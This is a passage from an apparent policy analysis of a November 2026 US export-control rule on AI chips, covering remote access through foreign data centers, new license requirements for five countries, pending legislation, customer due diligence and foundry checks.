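BIS could notify chip suppliers that every sale to a particular operator needs a license, much as it notified Nvidia in 2022 about sales to China. It could also take the more severe step of putting the operator on the Entity List, which could cut off all the operator's sites from American servers, spare parts and software. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS mentions Entity List designations and "temporary export prohibitions" as possible consequences for foreign companies involved in evasion. BIS could list an operator that openly kept its tenant even if that did not count as evasion, because a listing does not require a violation.

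Such restrictions would hurt a cloud provider that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips much more than an operator with one full data center and no plans to expand. The operator would still need replacement parts and updates, but the threat of restrictions gives it less reason to drop its Chinese tenant, and it might keep collecting rent until the servers wear out.

### How BIS can regulate chips an operator already has

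BIS has a strong legal basis for regulating new shipments, because they are exports regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips. BIS had also used end-use controls before. In October 2022, for example, it required licenses for items going into supercomputers in China. BIS can require a license for the shipment and still accept its 2009 conclusion that a cloud provider exports nothing to its customers.

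Requiring a license from an operator that already has the chips is harder to justify. BIS relies on the concept of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use or end user even if the item stays where it is. Its best argument is that Congress wrote this concept into the Export Control Reform Act and applied it to foreigners as well as Americans. If an operator gives a Beijing lab exclusive use of a cluster for a year, it is natural to say that the chips have a new user.

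An operator could answer that the lab is only buying a service. The EAR describe an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and the lab never receives a server. The end use has arguably not changed either, since the operator still rents out computing power. BIS could reply that § 744.24 makes supplying covered customers a separate end use, so an operator changes the use when it crosses the threshold. But then BIS would be expanding the meaning of "transfer" by writing a new rule, and an operator could argue that only Congress can do that. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

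BIS seems to have the better argument when an operator dedicates a large cluster to a new Chinese tenant. Its case is weaker for a shared cloud service, where customers come and go and are not assigned particular machines, and weaker still for a lease that began before the rule. The Beijing lab that was using the chips in 2025 will be using the same chips for the same work on February 17, so neither the user nor the use will have changed. BIS might treat a renewal or a move to other servers as a transfer, but it is difficult to see how it could treat the arrival of that date as one.

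This may be why BIS threatened existing sites with future restrictions instead of declaring that they would be breaking the law. BIS can refuse to license an operator's next shipment even if it has no power over the current lease. The clause could therefore work fairly well without BIS having to defend its reading of "transfer".

No lawsuit against the data-center control had become public by early December. The Export Control Reform Act makes such a lawsuit difficult because it exempts BIS's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies usually use to challenge regulations. An operator would have to show that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, or wait for BIS to penalize it and contest the penalty. The operator would also be suing the agency that decides whether it gets more chips.

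### Whether earlier deployments were legal

In the rule, BIS also took positions on the legal status of data centers that had served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these positions "significant but contestable".

BIS's summary of the previous law shows how such a dispute can arise. BIS wrote that a license was already required to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China and the other listed places, or whose ultimate parent is there. If "for" refers only to chips that a Chinese-owned company receives, BIS was restating a requirement from 2023. But "for" might also cover chips that a foreign operator orders to fill a Chinese company's lease. On that reading, many earlier deployments needed licenses that nobody had applied for.

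The broader reading has some merit. A Chinese company that specifies a cluster, helps pay for it and rents all of it for years is in much the same position as an owner. BIS's old opinions on cloud services do not directly address this case. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes them as specific to their facts and never intended as comprehensive rules. Some earlier deployments were also illegal on any reading, for instance if the operator was secretly Chinese-owned.

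For an ordinary commercial lease, however, the operators have the stronger case. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR. In 2011 it used similar reasoning to decide that cloud providers did not need export licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In May 2025, when BIS warned data centers about training AI models for Chinese companies, it tied the license requirement to weapons and military intelligence. Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, wrote after the House vote on the Remote Access Security Act that cloud companies had based their compliance on BIS's position for nearly twenty years. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the November 2026 rule.

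BIS calls § 744.24 a "new control", and it would have had little reason to write one if the old rules had already covered these leases. Courts are also reluctant to let an agency punish people for conduct that its published interpretation allowed.

The question matters even if BIS never prosecutes anyone over an old lease. The EAR forbid anyone to use, service, sell or finance an item they know is connected to a violation of the regulations. If the original shipment was illegal, the operator could be breaking the law every day it runs the servers, and its lenders and repair contractors could also be at risk. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction.

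It also makes applying for a license risky. To get permission to continue, an operator has to tell BIS whom it has been serving and with how many chips. If BIS believes the earlier service was illegal, an operator that applies comes close to admitting a violation. Operators would be more willing to apply if BIS promised not to use the applications against them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

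Congress has been considering a simpler solution, the Remote Access Security Act, for more than two years. The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the government control and license, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and would let BIS penalize violations. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

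With this power, BIS would not have to show that anything had been transferred. It could require a license for a lease that began years ago, and for a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia, which § 744.24 apparently does not cover. It might also be able to penalize carelessness, since the definition includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", whereas § 744.24 requires knowledge.

The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. That version specifically mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights.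 The powers it grants would expire after ten years.

#### Whether the bill shows that BIS lacked authority

An operator challenging the rule would quote McCormick, who said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models remotely on American chips. The operator would argue that if BIS already had that authority, 369 members of the House would not have needed to vote to grant it.

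But legislators often propose bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted. The sponsors also described the gap differently. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear that cloud compute is subject to U.S. export control law", which sounds more like a clarification than a new power. In June 2026 Moolenaar and Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, arguing that existing controls did not adequately address rented chips. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

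Moolenaar then welcomed the November 2026 rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes". He did not question BIS's authority to issue the rule in that statement.

McCormick's claim also conflicts with the rule less than it first seems to, because BIS can lack authority over access itself and still have authority over the shipment of a chip to a data center that will provide the access. The bill is therefore poor evidence against the license requirement for new shipments, but better evidence against the 90-day clause, because access may be the only thing left to regulate under an old lease.

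#### Prospects in the Senate

McCormick and Wyden's bill went to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025, and the wtfvote.us page *Remote Access Security Act* lists no action after that. The bill's best chance of passing is probably as part of the annual defense bill, to which Congress often attaches other measures. It will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

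On December 3, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signaled support for adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to the defense package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Two days later, Senator Jim Banks said that export-control legislation from McCormick and two other Republicans, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, was already "baked into" the Senate's version (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)). McCormick's part may be the Remote Access Security Act, but neither report mentions that bill by name.

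Even if Congress passes the bill in December, it will not restrict any lease until BIS issues regulations specifying which items and users need a license for remote access. BIS might not finish those regulations before February 17.

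## The license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

BIS has a firmer legal basis for the second part of the rule, which controls where the chips themselves go. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, however small the order, unless the customer is an American company. BIS says it chose countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The public evidence of this risk is fairly good for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, weaker for Indonesia and weakest for Brazil.

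### A requirement based on destination

The data-center requirement in § 744.24 depends on which customers a site will serve, how much computing power they will get and what the supplier knows about them. The country requirement in § 742.6 has no compute threshold and applies whatever the customer plans to do. It is also easier for a seller to tell when the country requirement applies, because the seller will almost certainly know that it is shipping to Brazil but may not know that a data center has Chinese tenants. If a university in São Paulo orders one server with eight H100s for its own researchers, the seller needs a license. The server's aggregate TPP is about 127,000, roughly one percent of the amount at which § 744.24 would apply.

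Before November 2026, the university's supplier would not have needed a license. BIS said in its May 31 guidance that it was enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement only for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country.

Morrison Foerster points out that the new requirement also covers transfers within each of the five countries. A company in Penang that sells its used AI servers to another Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a license, even if the servers arrived lawfully years ago. Companies do not need a license to keep using servers they already have.

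Both requirements can apply to one shipment. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sends 400 of Nvidia's B200 chips, with an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million, to a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor, knowing that the operator plans to rent all of them to an AI developer in Beijing. The server maker needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, and also because chips with more than 12 million aggregate TPP will serve a covered customer. It could presumably seek both permissions in one application. The table shows how the license requirements change with the owner, tenant and location, assuming that the site has no other Chinese customers.

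| Where the 400 chips go | Who rents them | License because of the country? | License because of the data center's customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned site in Johor | Developer in Beijing | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned site in Johor | Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| American-owned site in Johor | Developer in Beijing | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| American-owned site in Johor | Malaysian bank | No, with monthly reports | No |
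| German-owned site in Frankfurt | Developer in Beijing | No | Yes |

If the Beijing developer rented only 300 of the chips in the Malaysian-owned site, their aggregate TPP would be 10.8 million, and only the country requirement would apply.

BIS will review each application individually and weigh US national security interests, according to *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (Lucas, 2026). Chinese-owned buyers in the five countries face the older, stricter presumption of denial.

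BIS's broad view of what counts as an in-country transfer creates a difficulty. Under § 744.24, BIS treats an operator that reassigns chips to a Chinese customer as having transferred them, even though the chips stay in their racks. If the same reasoning applied to the country requirement, a cloud provider in Singapore might need a license whenever it reassigned even one chip from one local customer to another, because the requirement has no minimum threshold. That would be unworkable, and BIS can hardly intend it. More likely, BIS will require a license only when the hardware changes hands. But then "transfer" would mean one thing in § 742.6 and another in § 744.24, and an operator challenging the data-center requirement could cite the inconsistency as evidence that BIS had interpreted the word too broadly.

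### The exemption for American companies

The country requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the parties meet the reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster says the exemption depends on the "ultimate consignee" or the "end user". The ultimate consignee is the main recipient of the goods abroad, and may differ from the end user. An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive chips without a license. It should also qualify if it installs them in a local landlord's building, since the landlord supplies only space and power.

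The reverse arrangement is harder to classify. A Malaysian operator might buy chips to rent all of them to an American AI company. The consignee would be the operator, which is not American. The operator could argue that its American tenant is the end user, because BIS treats a Chinese tenant as a new user when it applies § 744.24. BIS could answer that the American company never receives the hardware. BIS should settle this in guidance, since many operators in Southeast Asia build for large American tenants.

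#### What the reports contain and who files them

The exempt companies' suppliers must give BIS monthly reports. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, writes that the reports cover the equipment, its processing capacity, the quantities, the recipients and the other participants in each transaction. He says the exempt companies must file them, whereas Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must. The law firm's account fits better with the EAR, which usually assign duties to whoever moves the item. The exempt company is often also the one moving the item, because a large cloud provider may ship servers to its own foreign subsidiaries.

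Over a year, the reports would show BIS roughly how many new chips each American company had placed in each of the five countries. BIS could compare these totals with the space and power available at the sites. A comparison of that kind made the Thai orders in the Supermicro case look suspicious. But because a report comes with or after a shipment, it does not give BIS a chance to refuse the shipment.

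#### Who bears the burden

Most of the burden falls on buyers that are not American. They include local companies, universities and government laboratories, as well as foreign firms such as a Japanese telecom company or a French bank with a data center in Singapore. Their suppliers must apply and wait, possibly for the 90 days that the EAR allow BIS, while an American competitor in the same country can take delivery at once. A small buyer may find this harder than a large one, because an application for eight chips needs much of the same paperwork as one for 8,000.

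The Brazilian Association of Software Companies (ABES) warned on November 17 that the rule could raise costs, hinder investment in AI and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage to American ones. The complaint about unequal treatment is justified because, as Queiroz observes, a Brazilian company may need permission to equip a data center when an American multinational making a similar investment in Brazil does not.

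BIS has a reasonable security argument for treating American-owned buyers differently. US prosecutors can easily pursue American parent companies, which have a lot to lose. The largest smuggling allegations also concern Asian-owned recipients. Supermicro, whose employees are accused of diverting servers, is American, but those servers went to foreign buyers, and the exemption depends on the buyer's nationality. If OBON, the Bangkok firm in that case, ordered the same servers today, its supplier would need a license.

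The exemption gives buyers a reason to pose as American. A smuggler could register a holding company in Delaware and present it as the parent of a business in Kuala Lumpur. The buyer would not qualify, because registering a company does not move its headquarters, but a seller might find it hard to tell. Smugglers could use front companies, such as those Shao allegedly used to buy servers for Megaspeed, to fake an American parent as easily as a Thai one, although the monthly reports would at least give BIS a name to investigate.

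#### Shipments already on the way

BIS included a 30-day clause, running to December 19, 2026, for chips that were already in transit when the rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster describes the clause as conditional and says it applies to qualifying shipments. A server that was on a plane to Singapore on November 19 might therefore qualify, but one that the buyer had paid for and the manufacturer had not yet shipped apparently would not. This is a serious problem for buyers of AI chips, who often order months ahead. A Malaysian operator that signed a contract in September for delivery in January now needs its supplier to obtain a license in time, and may owe rent on the building meanwhile.

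### Restored requirements for other countries

The five countries join a larger group for which BIS has restored earlier license requirements. Country Group D:1 contains countries of national security concern, such as Vietnam. Group D:4 contains countries of concern over missile technology, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Starting in 2023, BIS required licenses for advanced AI chips going to both groups and to the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. The AI Diffusion Rule then replaced these requirements with the worldwide requirement that BIS declined to enforce.

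That left it unclear whether BIS would enforce the license requirement on a sale to an Emirati-owned company in Abu Dhabi. BIS's May 2026 guidance, read literally, suspended enforcement of the destination requirement for every buyer without a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, which would have included the Emirati company. But the guidance also referred to destinations that had needed licenses before the AI Diffusion Rule as though their status had not changed. BIS has removed the doubt for future shipments by restoring the older requirements.

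The American exemption covers only the five newly added countries. An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own site in Malaysia with a monthly report, but it cannot use the exemption for a site in the United Arab Emirates, which is in D:4. Local buyers in the five countries, however, could face stricter review than those in D:4. If BIS has also brought back its 2023 review policy for D:4 countries, an Emirati-owned buyer starts from a presumption of approval, while a Singaporean-owned buyer gets case-by-case review.

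### The power to add countries

The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's National Security Adviser, according to BIS. Marco Rubio currently holds both posts, so Lutnick would consult him in either case. The consultation requirement does not give Rubio a veto. The clause does not mention Treasury, although BIS credited Treasury with helping to write the rule.

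Designation should let the department respond faster than it could by writing a new regulation, which matters because smugglers can change their routes. If licensing makes it harder to buy servers through Malaysia, a front company can place its next order from a country that is not on the list. However, designation helps only if the Commerce Secretary is willing to use it, and the department had gone more than a year without adding a company to the Entity List.

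### Why BIS chose these five

In the summary of the rule, BIS writes that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and in the explanation that follows it calls the risk "unacceptable". The second description is stronger, since a risk can be higher than normal and still be tolerable. BIS did not mention the five countries in its press release.

The evidence is strongest for **Malaysia**. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade is consistent with large-scale smuggling. C4ADS traced some diverted shipments through the country, and Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate was a very large buyer. The Malaysian government began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, in response to American pressure.

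Megaspeed and Aperia are based in **Singapore**, where Aperia's head is on trial over an alleged smuggling operation. The risk comes less from Singapore's data centers than from its trading companies, which can order servers from an office with two employees and have them delivered elsewhere. Because the license requirement depends on the chips' destination, a requirement for Singapore alone would not cover servers that a Singapore firm ordered but had shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. Listing both countries therefore makes more sense than listing only one.

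The main argument for including **Thailand** is that OBON's server orders were very large for a country with so little data-center capacity. BIS's Entity List additions of November 23 also extended to Thailand.

The best-known example from **Indonesia** involves chip rental, which was lawful at the time. In 2025 the telecom company Indosat reportedly bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta, where INF Tech, an AI developer from Shanghai, was to use them. Section 744.24 now restricts exactly this business, but it is not diversion if the chips stayed in Jakarta. Indonesia may be on the list because it is an obvious destination for smugglers and Chinese tenants who leave Malaysia. BIS could reasonably want to prevent that move, though it would be acting on a prediction.

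Explanations of the whole list show the same confusion between diversion and renting. Lucas describes the risk as both illegal shipments to China and Chinese companies' use of the equipment to get around American restrictions. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, links the tighter restrictions on the region to a loophole used by Chinese firms. Section 744.24 already deals with large-scale renting everywhere, so a separate requirement for five countries adds most where the hardware itself might be diverted. Renting would still help explain the choice of Southeast Asia.

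#### Brazil

Brazil is the only Latin American country among the five. Queiroz notes that BIS names no Brazilian company involved in diversion and presents no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil. He calls the listing a preventive decision, which seems right.

One of two plausible explanations for Brazil's inclusion is that Chinese companies are looking there for computing capacity. ABES says that the country's energy supply and growing AI market have been attracting foreign companies to its data-center sector. TikTok, which ByteDance controls, announced a very large data center in the northeastern state of Ceará in 2025. Much of TikTok's computing serves its video recommendations, which § 744.24 exempts. BIS's summary of the country requirement includes no such exemption, so requiring a license for chips sent to Brazil would give BIS some control over a project like this even if a Brazilian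 company owned the servers.

Politics may also explain Brazil's listing, but ByteDance's plans are the better explanation. Galão (2026), in *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*, describes rising tension between President Trump and the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, over the chip restrictions and American pressure on Brazil's farm exports. A government already in a trade dispute with Brazil would have had less reason to leave it off the list. But the tension does not show that politics produced the listing, since Singapore has much better relations with Washington and is also on the list. BIS could end the speculation by publishing its reasons.

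#### Countries that BIS left off

Chips going to some countries not on this list need a license anyway, because those countries are in D:1 or D:4. Vietnam, which appeared alongside Malaysia in the shipments that C4ADS traced, is in D:1. D:4 includes Gulf states, where Chinese developers had also been looking for chips to rent.

India's absence from the list is the most puzzling. C4ADS traced diverted shipments through India too, whereas no comparable public evidence explains Brazil's inclusion. All the shipments that C4ADS traced, through India and elsewhere, were together worth less than one percent of the orders attributed to OBON. A list based on the amount of diverted hardware could therefore leave India out, but including Brazil on it would be hard to justify. BIS may have given future risk more weight than past cases, or wanted to avoid a dispute with India.

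### The threat against countries that tolerate evasion

BIS also warned foreign governments that Commerce "will be actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. The warning is not limited to the five. Commerce would consider three kinds of measures against such a country:

- restrictions on its exports to the United States;
- new license requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status in the US export-control system, which could make other controlled goods harder to buy as well.

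It could also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them.

Import restrictions are the most unusual item on this list, because governments usually respond to export-control problems by limiting exports. They could also do the most damage. Malaysia packages and tests a large share of the world's chips and sells many of them to American customers, so a tariff on those goods would hurt companies that have never handled an AI server. The EAR do not give BIS power over imports. The administration would have to use another law, such as the one that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds after a Commerce investigation.

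A government that sees evidence of smuggling and does nothing would clearly "tolerate" it. It is less clear what BIS expects of a government that investigates slowly, or that has no law against renting computers to Chinese companies. Singapore can cite its inspection of Megaspeed and its prosecution of Aperia's head as proof that it does not ignore smuggling. None of the five governments has an obvious duty under its own law to stop a lease that only American rules forbid. If BIS wants them to stop such leases, it is asking them to help enforce a policy against their largest neighbor or trading partner.

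### How the governments responded

Malaysia publicly accepted the rule. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported on November 18, the day before the rule took effect, that the country's trade minister had told data-center operators to comply. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, and those data centers are of little use without American chips. Open defiance would have risked the penalties BIS had just described. The government can also easily promise that operators will comply, since BIS rather than Malaysia decides on the licenses.

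Singapore defended its standing and asked Washington for more details. It depends on its reputation as a reliable place to trade, so being labeled a diversion risk could hurt it beyond the data-center business. It also wanted details because many multinational companies run their Asian operations from Singapore, and those without an American parent need to know how BIS will treat them.

For Thailand and Indonesia, the dispute is partly about future growth, since both have smaller data-center industries than Malaysia and could have gained from operators seeking an alternative to it. Because the license requirement now covers all three countries, operators can no longer avoid it by moving a project from Johor to Jakarta or Bangkok. All five governments can press for changes by commenting on the rule.

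Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported on November 17 that Brazil's government was assessing the effect of the restriction, which also applies to chips that American companies design and have made elsewhere. ABES wanted the government and industry to approach the American authorities together.

The license requirement directly affects the Brazilian government as a customer. To make Brazil less dependent on foreign computing infrastructure, its science ministry plans to spend about 1 billion reais on expanding public computing capacity for AI through the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. Queiroz estimates that meeting the performance requirements could take thousands of advanced chips. BIS makes no exception for public institutions, so the government could choose a supplier and set aside the money but still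 have to wait for a US license.

Brazil has also introduced Redata, an incentive program for companies that build data centers. The American exemption could distort its results, because Brazilian-owned and American-owned projects would receive the same incentives but only the Brazilian-owned ones would need licenses for their chips. Lula's government could ask BIS for faster licenses, or for an exemption for universities and public laboratories. Either would be easier for Washington to grant than removing Brazil from the list, though the quarrel over farm exports makes any concession harder to negotiate.

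## Customer checks by chip sellers, data centers and foundries

A supplier often can't tell whether it needs a license without finding out who owns its customer and who rents the customer's machines. According to BIS's summary, the rule requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including checking for any ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country.

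The summary does not specify which documents to collect or how far up a chain of companies to look. It presents the checks as part of complying with the license requirement for data centers. Under that wording, a company breaks the law by moving chips without a license it knew it needed, not simply by failing to fill in a questionnaire. A distributor that asks no questions and sells to an honest customer has probably not broken the law. But if the customer is renting thousands of chips to a company in Shenzhen, BIS can argue that the distributor deliberately avoided the facts, which can amount to knowledge under the EAR.

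### What each company has to learn, and when

An exporter needs to know where its customer and the customer's ultimate parent are headquartered, who else owns or controls the customer, and which data center will house the chips. It also needs to know roughly how much computing power that data center and any linked sites supply to covered customers, because § 744.24 applies only above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. This information is hard to get because it concerns the customer's own customers.

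Only what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction counts, so it needs answers to its questions before it ships the chips, and should ask again for the next order. If it learns in March that a site it supplied in January has a large Chinese tenant, it must take that into account before shipping anything to the site in April.

A data-center operator has to collect the same information about its tenants and keep it current. It should check a tenant's ownership before signing or enlarging a lease, and arrange to hear about changes between checks. It also needs to keep a running total of the computing power it supplies to covered customers.

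Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, rarely know which data center will use their chips. They ship to a chip designer or a packaging company, often months before anyone installs the finished product. But a foundry can learn who owns the designer and roughly how powerful the chip is, and BIS has separate rules about both.

### Warning signs

BIS's general list of red flags includes customers who will not say how they plan to use a product, orders that do not fit the buyer's business, and deliveries to a freight forwarder. For AI chips, BIS has added red flags such as a data center that cannot show it has enough electricity and cooling for the servers it ordered. Megaspeed, a new company that bought chips on a huge scale from a two-person office, should have prompted questions.

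A seller that notices a red flag must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the answers do not resolve the concern, the seller should request an advisory opinion or apply for a license, as BIS (2025) explained in its January 2025 foundry rule. The seller can also turn down the order.

A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it knew about a prohibited use. It could face civil penalties, be added to the Entity List and, if it acted willfully, face criminal charges.

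### What lawyers recommend

Law firms advise doing more than the minimum. Morrison Foerster tells operators, cloud providers, designers, foundries and packagers to review their customer checks, contracts and supply chains promptly. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recommends updating compliance procedures. Writing about the bill in Congress, Wise (2026) predicted in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that cloud companies would need to verify customers and document individual transactions. The same steps suit the November 2026 rule.

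The advice is not law, but the EAR do require companies to keep export records for five years. If BIS later claims that an operator knew its tenant had a Chinese parent, a dated ownership statement and a copy of the tenant's company registration are useful evidence that it did not.

A careful operator would also write the checks into its leases. A lease could require the tenant to name its ultimate parent and report any change of owner, which the operator might otherwise learn about only from the news. It could also let the operator end the service if the tenant's answers proved false.

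### A Chinese-owned reseller in Singapore

Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 125 servers, containing 1,000 H100s, from the local distributor of an American brand in mid-2026. The distributor needed no license at the time. In January 2027, a cloud reseller in Singapore offers to rent all the chips from the operator. The reseller belongs to an offshore holding company, which belongs to a technology group in Hangzhou.

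The reseller is a covered customer because its ultimate parent is in China, even if it plans to rent the chips only to banks in Jakarta. The 1,000 chips exceed the threshold, so the operator needs a license before service begins if it knows who owns the reseller.

| Company | What it can see | What it probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| American server brand | The distributor's order, and perhaps the operator's name from warranty records | The operator's tenants |
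| Distributor | The operator, its owners and the delivery address | Tenants that arrive after the sale |
| Malaysian operator | The reseller's registration, its directors and the name of the holding company | Who owns the holding company |
| Singaporean reseller | Its Chinese parent and its own customers | How much the site supplies to other covered customers |

On its own, the operator can trace the reseller's ownership only as far as the holding company. Singapore's company register lists the holding company's name, but many offshore financial centers do not publish the names of a company's owners, so the operator has to ask the reseller.

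If the reseller names the Hangzhou group, the operator must get a license or cut the lease to 758 chips. A refusal to answer is a red flag, and the operator cannot safely go ahead. But if the reseller lies and produces convincing papers, the operator probably lacks knowledge and so needs no license. A Chinese-owned company then gets more computing power than the threshold allows, even though the operator did its checks.

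The reseller knows the truth but probably does not have to apply for the license. The party making the transfer must apply, and in this lease that seems to be the operator, since the reseller only receives the computing power.

The same false answer can mislead the companies that supplied the servers. If the operator orders 500 more chips in March, the distributor may ask who its tenants are. The operator truthfully says that it rents to a cloud company in Singapore and passes on the reseller's papers. The distributor forwards them to the American brand. All three companies then have ownership records that come only from the reseller.

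The license requirement for Malaysia helps with the new chips because the distributor must apply to BIS for a license regardless of what it knows about the tenant, and BIS can check the reseller's owners against intelligence the distributor lacks. For a similar site in Japan, no company would have to involve BIS unless it knew about the Chinese parent. The country requirement also probably does not affect the 1,000 chips already in Malaysia if the operator only rents them out.

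Checking ownership would be even less useful if the reseller belonged to Singaporeans and rented the chips to the Hangzhou group. Its ownership records could be complete and accurate and still show no connection to China. The operator would have to learn who the reseller's customers were, and the reseller might regard their names as a trade secret.

### Why BIS presumes that advanced chips are AI chips

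A chip designer without a factory usually relies on two kinds of company to make its chips. A front-end fabricator creates the circuits on a silicon wafer through steps such as photolithography and etching, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes. An outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) packages and tests the chips under contract.

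Neither can easily tell whether a designer is lying about a chip's purpose. Until 2025, one of BIS's main warning signs for foundries was an order for a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A designer could order chips with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to build them into a more powerful package. Some contracts also barred foundries from analyzing the design files, and even a foundry that could analyze them might struggle to work out how fast a chip would be.

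In 2024 TSMC reportedly stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. It now presumes that a logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made with 16/14-nanometer or more advanced technology belongs in category 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The presumption covers many processors for phones, cars and network equipment. The foundry or OSAT has to treat the chip as a controlled AI chip unless it can overcome the presumption.

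The South Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, lists three ways to overcome it under the January 2025 rule:

- **An approved or authorized designer.** BIS approves designers individually. A designer can be authorized without individual approval if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agrees to supply information that the foundry reports to BIS.
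- **A check by the foundry.** The foundry itself verifies that the chip is below the limit.
- **A check by an approved OSAT.** An OSAT on BIS's list packages the chip and verifies that the finished product is below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion.

Smaller designers without approved status mainly used the checks by foundries and OSATs, according to 이.

### What BIS removed in November 2026

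If a designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, any of the five countries or a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, only the designer's own status can now overcome the presumption, not checks by the foundry or OSAT company. Designers headquartered in the five countries cannot use authorized status, because none of the five is in the eligible country groups. They need individual approval from BIS, or the manufacturer needs a license.

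For example, a company in Singapore might design a 7-nanometer chip with 10 billion transistors for internet routers. Before November 2026, an approved OSAT could count the transistors and ship the chip without asking BIS. Now the OSAT can't use the count to do this, even though the chip has only an eighth as many transistors as an H100.

BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from getting chips made through designers in other countries. It says in the rule's summary that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. 이 describes the target more specifically as Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip below the transistor limit and have it made in South Korea or Taiwan. In a related action in January 2025, BIS put two companies in Singapore and 14 in China on the Entity List.

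The change also has a technical justification. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. A chip with the same performance per transistor would reach the 4,800 threshold with about 24 billion, so a designer as good as Nvidia could in principle build a controlled AI chip that passed the 30-billion-transistor test. The comparison is rough because designers use transistors for different purposes, but it suggests that a transistor count is not enough to identify an AI chip.

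BIS could instead have lowered the limit, which would have covered more small AI chips and still let a router company show that its product was harmless. But a lower limit would also have affected designers in countries that BIS trusts, and it would not have helped if a foundry or OSAT had done the check badly.

The change also affects Chinese designers, including those that do not make AI chips. Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, for example, has about 19 billion transistors, so it would have been under the limit. A Chinese designer of a similar chip can no longer rely on being under the limit if it uses a foreign foundry, and BIS may be reluctant to approve it.

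Until the end of 2026, designers elsewhere can count as authorized without applying for individual approval if they are in an eligible country. After that, only applicants can be authorized, and their status lasts 180 days from the application. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this deadline from April 13, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. If BIS takes too long over an application, a small Taiwanese designer can still have an approved OSAT check its chip, an option a Singaporean designer doesn't have.

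The change also affects the companies that did the checking. Six of the 24 approved OSATs worldwide are South Korean, including Samsung, and they can no longer do this checking for designers from the listed countries.

### What companies object to

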